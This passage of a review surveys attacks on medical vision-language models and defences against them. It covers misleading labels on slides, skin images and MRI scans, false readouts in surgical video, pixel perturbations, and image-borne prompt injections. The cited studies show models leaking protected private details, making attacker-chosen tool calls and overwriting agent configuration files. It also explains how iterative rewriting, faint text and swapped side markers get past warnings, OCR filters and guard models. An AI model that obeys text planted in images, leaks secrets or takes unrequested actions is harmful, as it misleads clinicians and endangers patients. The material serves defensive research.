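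Trusting a pathologist's note is reasonable, since most of them are right. A model that just copies the notes will be correct about as often as they are, which in ordinary use is probably more often than if it studied the tissue. This makes the copying hard to notice, because a hospital that tests a model on slides with notes on them may measure the pathologists' accuracy and mistake it for the model's.

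A second experiment used much weaker evidence. The researchers invented a prostate cancer centre and an ovarian cancer centre, put one of the two logos on each of 30 slides, and asked the models which organ the tumour came from. A logo is some evidence of where a slide came from, but it shouldn't outweigh the tissue. With no logo, accuracy was 30% for Claude 3 Opus, 43% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18% for GPT-4o. The wrong logo lowered it to 9%, 7% and 0%, and the right logo raised it to at least 90% for all three.

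Telling the models to focus on the tissue and ignore labels and watermarks barely helped. In the best case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on slides with misleading writing rose from 2.8% to 6.5%, which could be chance. The researchers also asked the models to flag anything suspicious or conflicting, but the models flagged falsely labelled slides noticeably more often than unlabelled ones only on the thyroid question.

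### One word beside a skin lesion

All of those models date from 2024, and newer ones might do better. Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026 through their ordinary web interfaces. (All three have since been superseded.) The researchers used 52 close-up images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles, each confirmed by biopsy. They added a single word giving the opposite of the true diagnosis, either in small type in a corner of the image, in the file's metadata (the text fields stored with the picture), or in both. They showed each model each version three times.

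Without the word, accuracy was between 58% and 62%. With it, accuracy was zero in seven of the nine combinations of model and placement, and below 2% in the other two.

Accuracy on the rest of each answer, such as the patient's age and the location of the lesion, hardly changed, falling on average from 45.9% to 44.3%. A doctor reading the output would therefore see a wrong diagnosis with an equally plausible description.

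Two common checks for unreliable answers also failed. One is to ask the model how confident it is, but average confidence under attack was as high as before or higher. The other is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Each model contradicted itself on 15–25% of cases with the unaltered images but on only 0–2% with the altered ones, so a system that used agreement as a sign of reliability would have rated the answers about altered images as more reliable.

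These models were already poor at the task. Random guessing would score 50%, and Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas even without an attack. The prompt also forced a choice between "benign" and "malignant". A model that can barely detect the lesion has little evidence to weigh against a printed answer, so the same word might do less damage where the model can detect the abnormality clearly.

The metadata result is odd and potentially important because a word in the metadata is not part of the picture. Güler and colleagues could not determine which part of each web service had read it. A defence that inspects only the pixels would miss text in the text fields of a DICOM file.

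Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of images in *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, asking ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. The researchers inserted a false radiology report into the image. When the report was visible, every model reported a tumour in every healthy brain. A version that human reviewers could not see had less effect but still lowered median accuracy from 69% to 43%. A defensive prompt raised it to 56%, though three of the models still reported tumours in all the healthy brains.

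### False readouts in surgical video

Video raises the further question of how long false text must stay on screen to mislead a model. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, collected 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies, most of them 30 seconds long. Five of their eight tasks involved detecting a sponge, a needle or a specimen bag left in the body, bleeding, or a polyp. The other three were to name the stage of the operation, rate the surgeon's skill, and judge whether the surgeon had exposed the anatomy around the gallbladder well enough to cut safely.

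The attack was a line of text, shown in the corner of the screen, that imitated a detection program's output and gave a wrong result. The researchers ran the tests in February 2026, but on models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the average percentage accuracy across all tasks.

| Model | No attack | First frame only | Last frame only | First half of the clip | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
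| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80 | 71 | 73 | 54 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74 | 61 | 57 | 29 | 22 |
| o4-mini-high | 65 | 44 | 39 | 30 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70 | 39 | 59 | 26 | 16 |

Longer exposure did more harm, but the single-frame results may be more worrying. At 25 frames per second, one frame lasts 0.04 seconds, so a surgeon would be unlikely to read it, yet it lowered o4-mini-high's score by more than 20 points.

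For these models, putting a similar false statement in the written question did about as much damage as showing the readout throughout, so images were no safer than text. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that commands were less effective in images than in text. One possible reason for the difference is that a readout contains no instruction to follow, so the model only has to accept it as true.

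Zhang and colleagues looked at bleeding in more detail, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. In the clips with bleeding, a readout showing no bleeding lowered accuracy from 100% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to 42% for Qwen. In the clips without bleeding, a readout showing bleeding lowered accuracy from 90% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70% to 3% for Qwen. Making a model more cautious about missed bleeding would therefore protect against the first attack but probably make the second easier.

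The researchers also disguised the text, either as a routine equipment reading or as small red type. This generally weakened the attack. On the bleeding clips, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93% with the equipment reading and 87% with the red type, compared with 77% with the undisguised text. But o4-mini-high scored 50% with both the equipment reading and the undisguised text. Surgeons are used to seeing such readings on the screen, so Zhang and colleagues argue that a human watching the display is not a sufficient safeguard.

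### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

If false text affected only the final verdict, having the model describe the clip first might expose the contradiction. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the ten bleeding clips by telling each model to assess the fluid's colour, whether it was flowing, its source and its amount before deciding whether there was bleeding.

The false readout on screen made the models' intermediate descriptions less accurate, as well as their verdicts, though colour was the least affected. Without an attack, both Gemini models got every step right. Under attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 73–90% on the steps and 77% on the verdict. Accuracy for o4-mini-high fell to 37% on flow, 33% on quantity and 37% on the verdict.

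Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts perception rather than only overriding the final decision. The results fit that explanation, but the model may instead have accepted the readout first and then described the scene to match, because a model's written reasoning is not a direct record of how it reached its answer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when a model's intermediate steps contradict its verdict, for example when it describes active red fluid and then reports no bleeding. Under either explanation, this alarm can work only when the steps are still right, and here they were often wrong too.

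Step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results as a defence in itself. Under attack, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. The drop for o4-mini-high is about four answers out of 30 (ten clips shown three times each), so it may not be a real effect. The results suggest that a developer would have to test step-by-step reasoning separately for each model.

### Changes to the pixels without words

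A pixel perturbation contains nothing to read. Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, let q be the question and let f be the model. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ, q) ≠ f(x, q) and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where x + δ must still be a valid image. In a targeted attack, the first condition becomes f(x + δ, q) = y, where y is the answer that the attacker wants.

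The bound ε limits how much any single pixel value can change. A common choice is 16/255, which means that no value changes by more than 16 levels on a 256-level brightness scale, or about 6% of the range. The bound doesn't limit how many pixels change or guarantee that the changes are invisible. Distortions tend to stand out more on greyscale medical images than on colour photographs.

Attackers who have a copy of the model can calculate a suitable δ directly. Two studies from 2026 make different assumptions about what attackers can do without one.

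*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, assumes that attackers can send the model many altered images and see the score it gives each possible next word. They use these scores to judge whether a change brings the model closer to the answer they want. The paper tests the attack on two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, and a small general one, Qwen3-VL 4B. On multiple-choice questions with images, the attack changed more than 40% of the answers that were originally correct. It was less effective when it could alter only brightness and not colour, so greyscale images such as X-rays may be somewhat less vulnerable.

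This figure may overstate how easily altered images mislead these models. The questions came from MedXpertQA, a very hard exam, and some of a small model's correct answers on it are probably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. The assumption that an attacker can see the model's scores may matter less than it seems, because even if a hospital hides them, anyone can download these three models and experiment on their own copy.

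In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker has no access to the target model. They calculated the image changes on four freely available image encoders, then tested whether the altered images also misled six other models. The attack changes only the background and leaves the diseased area intact. To an encoder, the altered background resembles a picture with the false diagnosis written on it, although a human can't read anything there. The attack also draws the model's attention away from the lesion.

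The paper tested the attack on 1,000 images with a perturbation bound of 16/255. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving high scores to wrong but believable diagnoses. The attack scored 0.79 against InternVL 8B, 0.75 against Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 0.68 against the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision. It scored lower against Gemini 2.5 Pro (between 0.46 and 0.48) and MedVLM-R1 (0.39), both of which reason before answering. The paper also tested GPT-5, but its text and table give conflicting figures. These scores don't measure the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis.

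The attack was much stronger when the bound was looser. For Qwen, the score was 0.43 when values could move by 4 levels and 0.74 when they could move by 16. Disturbing the image before giving it to the model, for example by adding random noise, weakened the attack but did not stop it. The score fell to about 0.51 for Qwen and 0.32 for BioMedLlama-Vision. Three medical interns rated the altered images as better preserved than those from two rival attacks, though they may still have noticed something wrong. The method also needs background in the image, and a pathology slide may have very little.

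A radiologist could still find the lesion in such an image, but not if an attacker had erased it. Erasing the lesion may not change what the model reports, however. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) compares a model's answers on the same image with and without the lesion. The finding in its title suggests that some answers depend on something other than the lesion, such as the wording of the question.

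Movement, noise and faulty equipment can also degrade medical images without any attacker. *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* measured how well several models detected disease in brain MRI, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Even on clean images, the best accuracy in each category was only 76–78%. Llama 3.2 11B classified most images as diseased, while MedGemma classified most as normal. According to a trade-press article, *Medical VLMs Falter Under Common Imaging Artefacts*, weak artefacts reduced models' accuracy by between a few per cent and a little over ten per cent, and models flagged severely distorted images as unusable only 10–20% of the time. A model that accepts a badly damaged scan is unlikely to flag a subtle perturbation. Because ordinary artefacts also reduce accuracy, a study of perturbations should check how many answers random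 noise of the same size would have changed.

### How realistic are these attacks?

Most of the samples are small. Clusmann and colleagues had 18 patients, Güler and colleagues 52 lesions, and Zhang and colleagues ten clips for most tasks. Repeating each test three times shows whether a model is consistent, but it doesn't add patients. The effects of added words are too large to be due to chance, and the results from the 600 brain scans agree. Comparisons between models or between types of image are much less certain.

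*VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) used a larger sample, with more than 30,000 attacks generated from 5,000 radiology images, but its measurements are unclear. Language models scored the answers, and the paper reports, for example, that susceptibility to prompt injection rose by an average of 0.74 standard deviations, which doesn't show how many diagnoses changed. The paper also gives 0.85 on a similarity scale as the minimum similarity between altered and original images in one place and as the maximum in another.

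The age of the models is a bigger problem. The newest models in these studies are the three that Güler and colleagues tested in April 2026, and no one appears to have published a repeat on their successors. The trend so far is unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted false readouts better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in its study to benefit from the ethics prompt. Yet the newest models did worst, on a task that they could barely do anyway. These results don't justify assuming either that the problem has gone away or that current models would score zero.

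All of the deliberate attacks assume that someone can alter the image before the model reads it. To add words, an attacker needs only access to the disc or the image archive. Altering surgical video is harder, because the attacker has to intercept it between the camera and the model during an operation. The ICML attack perturbs the pixels of the image as the model receives it, whereas someone who tampers with a disc changes the file earlier. Hospital software may then rescale the image or adjust its contrast, which could weaken the perturbation.

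Güler and colleagues describe their result as a worst case because their attacker knows the true diagnosis and writes the opposite. That description fits an attacker who wants every answer to be wrong, but one who only wants melanomas to go unnoticed doesn't need to know which lesions are melanomas. They could write the same reassuring word on every image, which would mislead the model on the melanomas and do no harm on the moles.

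It is unknown how often such attacks happen, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of real ones. But pen marks can mislead a model without any attacker. Almost a fifth of slides at the German institutes were marked, so even a low rate of outdated or mistaken notes would affect real patients.

These experiments also leave out much of what a medical agent would have. The models mostly answered a question about one image or clip, with no referral letter, earlier scan or specialised detection software to contradict the false text. For the transferred X-ray, the letter might mention the nodule, contradicting the altered image. These studies did not test whether the agent would then rely on the letter or the image.

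## Do warnings and input filters work when the attack is inside an image?

Warnings and filters stop some commands hidden in images, but how many depends heavily on the model, and they do much less against false labels. A filter made for text can't detect either, because it searches strings and the small print in the margin of our X-ray is never converted to text. PromptGuard 2, which stopped the planted orders in the tests on medical text, would correctly pass the letter and the notes as harmless.

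Developers can adapt the text defences by warning the model about writing in images, or by transcribing the writing so that a filter can search it. They can also blur the writing, or degrade the whole image until the writing is illegible. Finally, they can use a second image-reading model to check for attacks before the first model answers.

### An attack that works on commercial models

Testing a defence requires an attack that works without it, and earlier image attacks rarely pushed leading commercial models into harmful actions. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image attacks could do this, using 100 questions about scanned documents, none of them medical. In one test, the system prompt contained a fictional person's private details and told the model not to reveal them. The attack succeeded if the answer contained the detail the attacker wanted. In the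 other test, the model had a tool it was supposed to use only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attack succeeded only if the model called that tool with exactly the arguments the attacker had chosen.

The commercial models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The older attacks obtained private details from these models in at most 1% of cases and triggered the tool call in at most 18%.

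Chen and colleagues then added one line of text to each image, dictating how the reply should begin. The model could follow this line and still answer the user's question, whereas older attacks required it to drop one task for another. After each failure, a second language model rewrote the line based on the target's reply, for up to 1,600 attempts per image. The attack extracted private details in 90% of cases from Claude and 99% from GPT-5.5 and Gemini. It triggered the tool call in 47% of cases with GPT-5.5 and Claude, and in 85% with Gemini.

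Rewriting the attack text accounted for most of the attacks' success on the two more resistant models, GPT-5.5 and Claude. When the researchers used prepared lines without rewriting them, the tool-call attack succeeded in only 6% of cases on each model. A hospital that tested either model with a fixed set of attacks could have concluded that it was fairly safe.

Someone who tampers with a disc can't make 1,600 attempts on the hospital's own system, but they can prepare the image elsewhere. Attacks prepared without seeing the hospital system's answers are weaker but still dangerous. Images tuned on Claude got GPT-5.5 to make the tool call in 20% of cases and got Gemini to do so in 39%. Lines tuned on one document and moved to another with a different question succeeded in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini.

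An attack that combines text with an image can succeed where text alone fails. Chen and colleagues simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a public chat channel. OpenClaw's prompt forbids the model to follow instructions in outside material, and the agent wraps strangers' messages in warnings. The attacker wanted the agent to overwrite one of its configuration files. Even after a long adaptive search, text alone never worked with GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases with Gemini. A simple text message with an adapted image worked in 90% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini.

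The researchers didn't test the image alone in this setting, so it is unclear how much the text contributed. The combination is still realistic in medicine, because someone who prepares a disc could alter both the referral letter and the X-ray.

The attack may work less well against a medical agent than it did in the experiments. The researchers put each image in the user's message, whereas an agent that fetches an X-ray from an archive receives it as a tool result. Developers train models to give tool results less authority than the user, so Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker there, but they did not test this.

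### Warnings about text in images

Chen and colleagues tested seven simple defences against the images they had tuned for the tool-call attack. The table shows the percentage of the 100 tasks in which the attack still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Warning that text in images is only data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Warning to use tools only at the user's request | 46 | 8 | 18 |
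| Heavy JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution, then restoring the size | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| OCR text with suspected attacks removed | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Full OCR text, marked as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

The two warnings in the prompt removed most of the attacks on Claude and Gemini but did little to protect GPT-5.5. Although the warning about tools described the style of attack used, GPT-5.5 still made the attacker's call in 46 of 100 cases. A hospital that switches models would therefore have to test its warning again.

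These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the researchers tuned the images against undefended models and did not adapt them afterwards. Such images are also fragile. Even with no defence, moving the line to another document and question lowered its success on GPT-5.5 from 47% to 30%. Some of the smaller reductions in the table may likewise come from disrupting a finely tuned attack, in which case an attacker could retune it with the defence in place. In the tests on medical text, rewriting the attacks on the best defence made them several times as successful.

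The study also didn't report how the defences affected answers about unattacked documents. By the test set out earlier, these defences lower attack success on images, but we don't know whether any loss of accuracy on unattacked documents is acceptable.

For medicine, a bigger limitation is that both warnings cover only instructions. The word "benign" printed beside a melanoma is not an instruction, so a model that treats all text in images as data will follow the warning and still take the word as information about the lesion. Warnings that do cover false labels barely helped with the pathology slides described earlier and only partly restored accuracy on the brain scans.

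### Transcribing the text first

OCR turns the writing in an image into text, so text defences can in principle be applied to it. Chen and colleagues used a small model, GPT-5-mini, to transcribe the images. When it also removed anything that looked like an attack, the tool-call attack still succeeded in 19–46% of cases. The main reason is probably that the target model received the image as well as the transcript, so the attacker's line was still in its input.

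The most consistent defence in the table kept the attacker's line in the transcript, but labelled the whole transcript as untrusted data, both before and after it, and told the model not to follow instructions inside it. This reduced attack success to 21% for GPT-5.5, 6% for Claude and 5% for Gemini. Perhaps the label helps the model recognise the same words in the image as untrusted. The study did not test an unlabelled transcript, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the label.

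An unlabelled transcript can make an agent more likely to follow planted commands. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B followed far more of them in an OCR transcript than in the page image. The two studies used different models and commands, but together they suggest that an agent should never receive OCR text as if it were part of the user's request.

With a scanned referral letter, a system can go further and replace the image with a filtered transcript. This doesn't work with an X-ray, whose transcript might contain an "R", a date and the patient's name but nothing about the lungs. The system could instead erase the writing from the X-ray and supply the transcript separately, marked as untrusted. None of the defences in the table did this.

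OCR also has to find the text. When Chen and colleagues made their line almost the same shade as its background, the attack stopped working on GPT-5.5 and Claude, but it still succeeded in 77% of cases on Gemini. They didn't check whether OCR could read such faint text. If it can't, the filter will miss the line even when the model follows it.

### Blurring suspicious text

TaCo-Guard, a defence for smart glasses, removes text from the image itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, developed it after placing printed commands in real rooms and photographing them through the glasses. It works in four steps:

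1. OCR software finds each piece of text in the photograph.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, gives each piece a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction.
3. The software blurs every piece that scores above 0.7.
4. The VLM receives the blurred photograph and answers the user's question.

The blurring happens before the visual encoder processes the image, so it doesn't come too late, as masking after encoding does.

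Li and colleagues tested TaCo-Guard with 12 VLMs on six kinds of attack. One was an instruction to describe stairs as flat ground, which resembles telling a medical model to report clear lungs. With the guard, this attack's success rate fell from 100% to 15% for Qwen3-VL-235B, from 88% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 62% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4 (all older models). Most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from only 26 photographs, and 15% would be four photographs.

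The paper says the blurring has a limited effect on normal use because it is selective, but doesn't measure this effect. It also doesn't test attackers who adapt to the defence, for example by trying to write text that the scoring model rates as harmless or that the OCR software misses.

Li and colleagues also built an early version of a defence inside the visual encoder. It compares the visual tokens of the original photograph with those of the blurred one and shifts any that differ unusually strongly towards their blurred counterparts. On the one task they tried, it lowered attack success from 35% to 8% for Llama 3.2 11B. Because it uses TaCo-Guard's blurred image as its reference, it can't correct for text that TaCo-Guard failed to find.

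### The writing that clinicians need

Blurring all text in a medical image would also remove text that clinicians need. In our X-ray, it would remove the attacker's small print along with the "R" that identifies the right lung. Readers use that marker to tell which lung has the nodule. An ultrasound image may show measurements that the operator made during the scan, and surgical video may show equipment readings.

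Selective blurring would probably leave the marker readable, whether it is true or false, because a single letter isn't an instruction. If someone replaces the "R" with an "L", nothing about the new letter would cause the scoring model to flag it, since thousands of genuine X-rays carry the same one. The word "benign" beside a melanoma could also get through. PromptArmor has the same weakness with persuasive text in written records.

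Some legitimate labels read like instructions. For example, a copy of a scan may carry the words "not for diagnostic use". Blurring this label would hide a warning that the agent should take into account.

A hospital could instead blur only unexpected text, because its own scanners print their labels in predictable places. This might catch an extra line in the margin. But it would work poorly with handwriting or with discs from other hospitals, and it wouldn't catch a false marker in the usual place.

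Compressing or shrinking the image avoids having to decide which text is suspicious, but it degrades the whole image. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, halving the resolution cut attack success on GPT-5.5 from 47% to 4%, the largest reduction for that model. Gemini could apparently still read the blurred line, and the attack on it succeeded in 57% of cases. An attacker might also compensate by using larger letters. Halving the resolution in both directions leaves a quarter of the original pixels, and the lost detail could include the edge of a small nodule. Many findings lack the strong contrast of printed letters, so they may well disappear while the attacker's text is still legible.

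### Guard models that read images

A guard model checks inputs before the main model answers and can block them. Many guards look for harmful content. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained one on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. It labels each input as safe or unsafe, names any category of policy the input violates and explains its decision. A false side marker violates no such policy, and neither does a line telling the system to report clear lungs, although that line could do great harm in a hospital.

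Input filters can miss harmful requests that a user submits as pictures. In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's moderation tool, which accepts images, flagged none of the attacks, and GuardReasoner-VL, a specialised guard, flagged between 3.6% and 15% of them.

A guard could instead look for attempts to divert the agent. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested six general-purpose VLMs in this role. They gave each model a user's request and a screenshot of a web page, and asked whether any text on the page would divert an agent from the request. The benchmark has 9,954 such pairs. Every page contained added text. On the harmless pages, this text was either consistent with the request or unrelated to it.

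| Model used as a guard | Attacks detected | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 73% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42% | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 12% |

GPT-5.6-luna, which has since been superseded, was the best guard, but it missed more than a quarter of the attacks and flagged one in nine harmless pages. Guards trained for this task might do better, but Lee and Choi did not test any.

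They also asked the models to mark the text that contained the attack. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-8B ranked attacks above harmless pages about equally well, but Qwen both detected the attack and marked the right place in 43% of cases, compared with 5% for Llama. A defence that blurred whatever a guard like Llama marked would usually leave the attack in place and blur something else, which on an X-ray could be a nodule.

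Lee and Choi then replaced each malicious command with text that fitted the user's request, keeping the same position and style. A guard responding to the text's meaning should have stopped flagging these cases. Of the cases where each model had originally detected the attack, GPT-5.6-luna stopped flagging 80%, and Gemma 3 only 23%. A guard that reacts to the appearance of added text would raise false alarms in radiology, where genuine labels are also overlaid on the image.

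### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose a detector catches 83% of attacked images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which is better than any of the guards above. Suppose also that an attacker has altered one image in 10,000. Nobody knows the true rate, but this one is useful for illustration. Among a million images, the detector would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
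|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| Clean | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Of the 50,078 alarms, 83 are real. In symbols, if A means that the image is attacked and F that the detector flags it, then

P(A | F) = (0.83 × 0.0001) / (0.83 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0017

A department that takes 500 images a day would get 25 false alarms daily and a real one roughly every 24 days, so about one alarm in 600 would be real. Staff who have checked hundreds of false alarms in a row may no longer look carefully when a real one arrives.

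Catching more attacks would barely help, because even a detector that caught all of them would raise only 100 real alarms out of about 50,000. For half of all alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag no more than about one clean image in 12,000.

Tests of detectors are rarely large enough to establish such a low rate. *MPIDetector* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks often contain only attacks, so they can't measure false alarms. Its own visual tests add 1,072 harmless images, 1,000 of them from a yoga-pose collection. If a detector flagged none of these, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 0.3%, about 36 times too high. Results on yoga photographs are also weak evidence of how a detector would treat labelled X-rays.

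The share of alarms that are real depends strongly on how common attacks are. If one image in 100 were attacked, perhaps because the hospital screened only discs from an untrusted source, about one alarm in seven would be real. If the agent refuses to answer after an alarm, 5% of patients with clean images lose its help. A false alarm does much less harm if the system instead answers again with more protection.

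### Attacks that contain no text

OCR can't detect a pixel perturbation, because there are no characters to extract. Blurring suspicious text and filtering the transcript fail for the same reason. Defences against pixel perturbations have to work on the whole image or on the model's internal response to it.

*AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared several such defences on four older open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The attacker had full access to the undefended model and designed the perturbations to force a particular output, such as a web link or an unwanted tool call. The table gives the range across the four models. "Performance kept" is the average score on 13 ordinary benchmarks, as a percentage of the undefended model's score.

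| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86–90% | 100% |
| DiffPure | Adds noise, then redraws the image with a diffusion model | 0% | 68–89% |
| GTM | Masks the 5% of visual tokens with the most influence on the output | 0.1–1.8% | 80–95% |
| ASTRA | Steers the model away from a known attack pattern | 2–82% | 74–102% |
| AVERT | Removes unusual signals, but only from suspicious answers | 0.1–0.6% | 96–99% |

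DiffPure stopped every attack, but it reduced performance most on documents, charts and web pages, because redrawing an image erases fine text. None of the benchmarks was medical. Redrawing an X-ray might also erase a small nodule or create something that looks like one.

AVERT, the method that Nguyen and colleagues developed, tries to avoid this cost by intervening only when the answer itself looks suspicious:

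1. The model answers as usual. Meanwhile, AVERT compares its internal response to the image with typical responses to clean images and finds the most unusual patterns.
2. AVERT calculates how likely the same answer would be with those patterns removed. A forced answer usually becomes much less likely, because it depends on them.
3. It also calculates how likely the answer would be if the user had asked something unrelated, such as a sum. A forced answer often remains likely, because the attacker chose it without knowing the question.
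4. If either test gives a suspicious result, the model answers again with the unusual patterns removed. Otherwise the first answer stands.

During development, these tests flagged 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of clean answers. The false-alarm rate is about the same as in the worked example, but here a false alarm leads only to a second answer, which may be slightly worse, and no clinician has to check the alarm.

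Using Qwen2-VL, Nguyen and colleagues also tested AVERT against attackers who knew how it worked. Perturbations designed to survive the removal step succeeded in 23–26% of cases, compared with 75–84% for the same images without the defence. Perturbations designed to escape the tests in steps 2 and 3 as well succeeded in at most 15% of cases, but those images hardly worked on the undefended model either. The researchers made only 12 images for one version of each test and 48 for the other, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

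Several limits would make AVERT hard to use in a hospital. It needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot protect commercial models that a hospital uses over the internet. It also needs a record of typical responses to clean images, and a rare disease may deviate from that record as much as an attack does. The study covers attacks that force the model to output a chosen piece of text. If a perturbation instead makes the model read a nodule as normal lung, the model still gives an ordinary answer to the question asked, so the unrelated-question test would probably not flag it. The other test might, but the study did not try such an attack.

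Commercial models may still be vulnerable to perturbations, even though few attacks succeeded in the tool-call experiments by Chen and colleagues. Perturbations calculated on freely available models worked on the commercial ones in at most 10% of cases, and two of the three methods never succeeded. However, a tool call requires a long, exact output, and a single wrong character can make it fail. It may be easier to change the answer to a question such as "benign or malignant?", because the attacker only has to switch the model from one answer to the other. As described earlier, Ghosh and colleagues misled models to which they had no access by perturbing medical images.

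### A guarantee against small changes

Randomised smoothing is unusual among these defences because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each and returns the most common answer across the copies. A carefully calculated perturbation has to work despite the noise, and if it is small enough, it can't change the result.

Let f be the original model and x the image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The noise η has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each pixel value. The smoothed model g returns the answer that f(x + η) gives most often. If that answer has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, then g gives the same answer for every altered image x + δ with

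√(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) < R, where R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius R is about 0.32. More noise increases the radius if the model's answers stay as consistent, but it also makes the image harder to read. A σ of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and a faint nodule may be hard to see through that much noise.

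The system has to estimate p by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all give the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375. If 10,000 copies agree, the radius is 0.80, so a hundred times as much computation roughly doubles it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a system can use a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of samples with little loss. Because a VLM answers in free text, another classifier has to decide which answers count as the same, and the paper's theory allows for a limited error rate in that step.

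Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) report the main medical result in *SafeMed-R1*. They trained small Qwen models on questions about eight types of medical image, including X-rays, CT scans and microscope slides. With ordinary training, the models answered about 95% of questions correctly on clean images and about 25% under a perturbation attack. The SafeMed-R1 method, which combines randomised smoothing with training on perturbed images, scored 84% under the same attack. This result doesn't show what smoothing would achieve alone. The 84% was also measured against only one attack, so it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for every perturbation within the radius.

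A radius of 0.32 is very small for a medical image. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 512 by 512 greyscale X-ray by the same amount, the guarantee holds only for changes of up to 0.0006 per pixel, about a sixth of one level on a 256-level brightness scale. The perturbations described earlier could change each value by up to 16 levels. If every pixel changed by that much, the total change, measured the same way as the radius, would be about 32, or 100 times the radius.

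Visible text changes an image by far more than the guarantee covers. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1, which exceeds the radius, and a line of print that does this to 2,000 pixels is a change of about 45. Random noise also leaves large letters readable. If someone has printed "benign" beside a melanoma, the model may read the word in every noisy copy and give the same wrong answer. Then p would be close to 1, and the smoothed model's wrong answer would be certified as stable.

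## Does safety training on text still hold when an image is added?

Recent general-purpose models mostly keep refusing harmful written requests when someone attaches an image. They refuse less reliably when the harmful content is in the image. Some medical models are poor at refusing harmful requests even without an image. There is much less evidence on whether a model that has learned to ignore planted instructions in text also ignores them in images.

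### Refusing requests and ignoring instructions

Safety training can mean training a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help using a CT scan for insurance fraud. It can also mean training the model to ignore instructions that appear in data, so that a command in a referral letter doesn't change its task.

Refusal protects against jailbreaks but does little for our transferred X-ray, because the radiologist's request is legitimate and "clear lungs" is an ordinary finding. Of the two behaviours, only ignoring planted instructions could help against the small print in the margin, and neither helps against a painted-out nodule.

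Images could weaken both behaviours for the same reason. The language model inside a VLM usually learns them from text, before it receives any images. The connector later maps images into the space the model uses for words, but the image vectors lie far from the word vectors. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM. Image vectors were more than 30 times as far from text vectors as text vectors were from each other. Behaviour learned in one region of the space may not hold in another, much as a classifier trained on adults' X-rays may misjudge children's.

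### When text safety must carry over

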